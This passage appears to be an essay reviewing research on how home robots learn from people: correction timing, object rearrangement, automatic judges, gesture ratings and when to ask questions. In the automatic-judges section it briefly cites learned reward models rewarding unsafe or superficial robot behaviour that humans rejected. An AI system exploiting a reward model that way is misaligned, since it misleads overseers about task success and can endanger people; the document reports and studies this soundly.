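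The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, given the robot's path and the correct goal. With Bayes' rule, the robot can then infer the goal from the timing of a correction. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug to the lower rack. The chance that the owner will step in at this point is 30 per cent if the mug belongs on the upper rack and 5 per cent if it belongs on the lower one. A correction now therefore favours the upper rack by 6 to 1. If the direction of her first push favours it by 5 to 4, the combined odds are 7.5 to 1. The probability that the mug belongs on the upper rack is then 88 per cent, compared with 56 per cent from the push alone.

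In the experiment, combining the timing with the place and direction of the first push gave a better estimate of the goal than either did alone, but only when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the robot's path. When those corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using the push alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm close to the goal.

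The benefit is therefore an earlier guess, which could let a robot start helping before the person has finished pushing. Since the analysis used recordings, it does not show how well this would work live. The meaning of the timing may also change as the robot improves. The same researchers previously found that people step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent, so corrections, like ratings of the virtual dog, depend on what people have come to expect.

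### Learning from a moved glass

When a person corrects a robot by moving its arm, the correction can have several explanations. An owner who pulls the arm away from a wine glass may also move it away from the mug next to the glass, lengthen its path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the robot instead repeat the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. If she moves only the glass, the robot can infer that the glass was the reason for the correction.

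In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore a cup beside it. None of the four models learned from examples of arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When the examples instead consisted of moving the laptop, one model learned something close to the right rule, two kept the arm away from too large an area, and the fourth did not connect the rule with the laptop.

This convincingly demonstrates that moving an object can resolve an ambiguity that remains when someone moves only the arm. But the researchers made all the examples themselves, so the work does not show that ordinary people would give such clear ones. At home, someone might also move a glass because she wants a drink, and the robot would need to know whether she was correcting it. The method therefore currently depends on deliberate teaching.

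### Do automatic judges make smiles unnecessary?

Some researchers think automatic judgement will let robots improve without constant supervision. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which robots work, a model assesses how well each attempt went and why, and the results train the next version. The paper argues that without such judgements, a failure is "just a failed video".

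Automatic judges seriously challenge the argument from abundance. An automatic judge can assess every load of dishes, including one at midnight when everyone is asleep. It does not need to film anybody's face or work out whether a smile was polite, and the same judge can serve ten thousand households. Judges should also improve as vision-language models do. If people's reactions mainly show whether the plates are in the rack, a camera pointed at the rack is a better source of that information.

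The opposing view is that much of what people want is not visible in the rack. Zhang and colleagues note that human labels can capture whether a grip is stable, what contact is acceptable and which unstated preferences people have. These are hard to infer from elapsed time or the positions of objects. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment on a real robot in which learned reward models assigned too much reward to behaviour that human evaluators rejected as unsafe or only superficially like the task. On this view, only the people in the kitchen can tell the robot whether its arm comes uncomfortably close or it makes too much noise during a phone call.

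That argument shows that robots need information from people, but not that the information must come from smiles. The owner can say once that she likes the mugs in a row, and an automatic judge can then check every load. Current judges may miss a misplaced mug, but better ones could catch it. The case for approval is stronger when people cannot state a preference in advance. Most people couldn't specify how fast a robot's arm may move near their face, but they know when it is too fast, and the limit may be different when a child is in the room.

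For some standards, checking the result directly is a better guide than the family's approval or an automatic judge's score. The robot can inspect the plates after the wash to find out whether they came out clean. If it relied instead on the family smiling at a well-spaced rack, it would learn what they believe about dishwashers, which may be wrong.

### Adjusting the robot's manner

The most promising approach seems to be to use demonstrations for basic movements, instructions for firm rules, automatic judges for practice when nobody is watching, and approval for adjusting how the robot behaves around people. Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures*. A language model wrote the code for gestures to go with 50 spoken phrases. Over five rounds, 250 people watched videos online, rated the gestures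 from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments. The researchers used the feedback from each round to improve the gestures in the next.

Ratings rose modestly on all three measures between the first round and the last. The average relevance rating for encouraging phrases, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while no group of phrases gained more than 0.32 in expressiveness. The largest improvements came from giving the model a record of past feedback, including a summary of people's comments, so the ratings account for only part of the improvement.

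The gestures also became less varied. After comments discouraged arm movements, the model largely stopped using the arms. Without the record of past feedback, the final version used the same four or five gestures for every kind of phrase. The study supports using approval to adjust a robot's manner, but its raters were deliberately grading videos. People who share a kitchen with a robot might care about other things, such as whether it blocks the fridge.

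### Noticing errors and deciding when to ask

Approval is also promising as an alarm, because the robot needs much less evidence to ask a question than to change its behaviour. Suppose that loading an item wrongly does 10 units of harm, asking a question does 1 unit of harm by annoying the owner, and her answer always prevents the mistake. The robot should then ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 10 per cent. If that probability is normally 5 per cent, and she is three times as likely to frown at a mistake as at a correct action, a frown raises it to about 14 per cent, which is enough to justify a question but far too little to conclude that the action was wrong.

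The robot that asked assembly workers whether everything was going to plan used their reactions in this way. An automatic judge can do the same. Liang, Lin and colleagues mention Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer's scores to decide when a robot should ask for human help.

A robot that used both alarms could catch errors that either one alone would miss. The assembly robot detected 38.5 per cent of errors from people's unprompted reactions, while GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36 per cent of setbacks from pairs of images. If their misses were independent, a robot with both would detect about 60 per cent. The figures come from different tasks, and the gain would probably be smaller because both alarms would miss a mistake hidden at the back of the rack. The robot would also raise the false alarms of both, and its owner may prefer to load the dishwasher herself if she has to answer too many needless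 questions.
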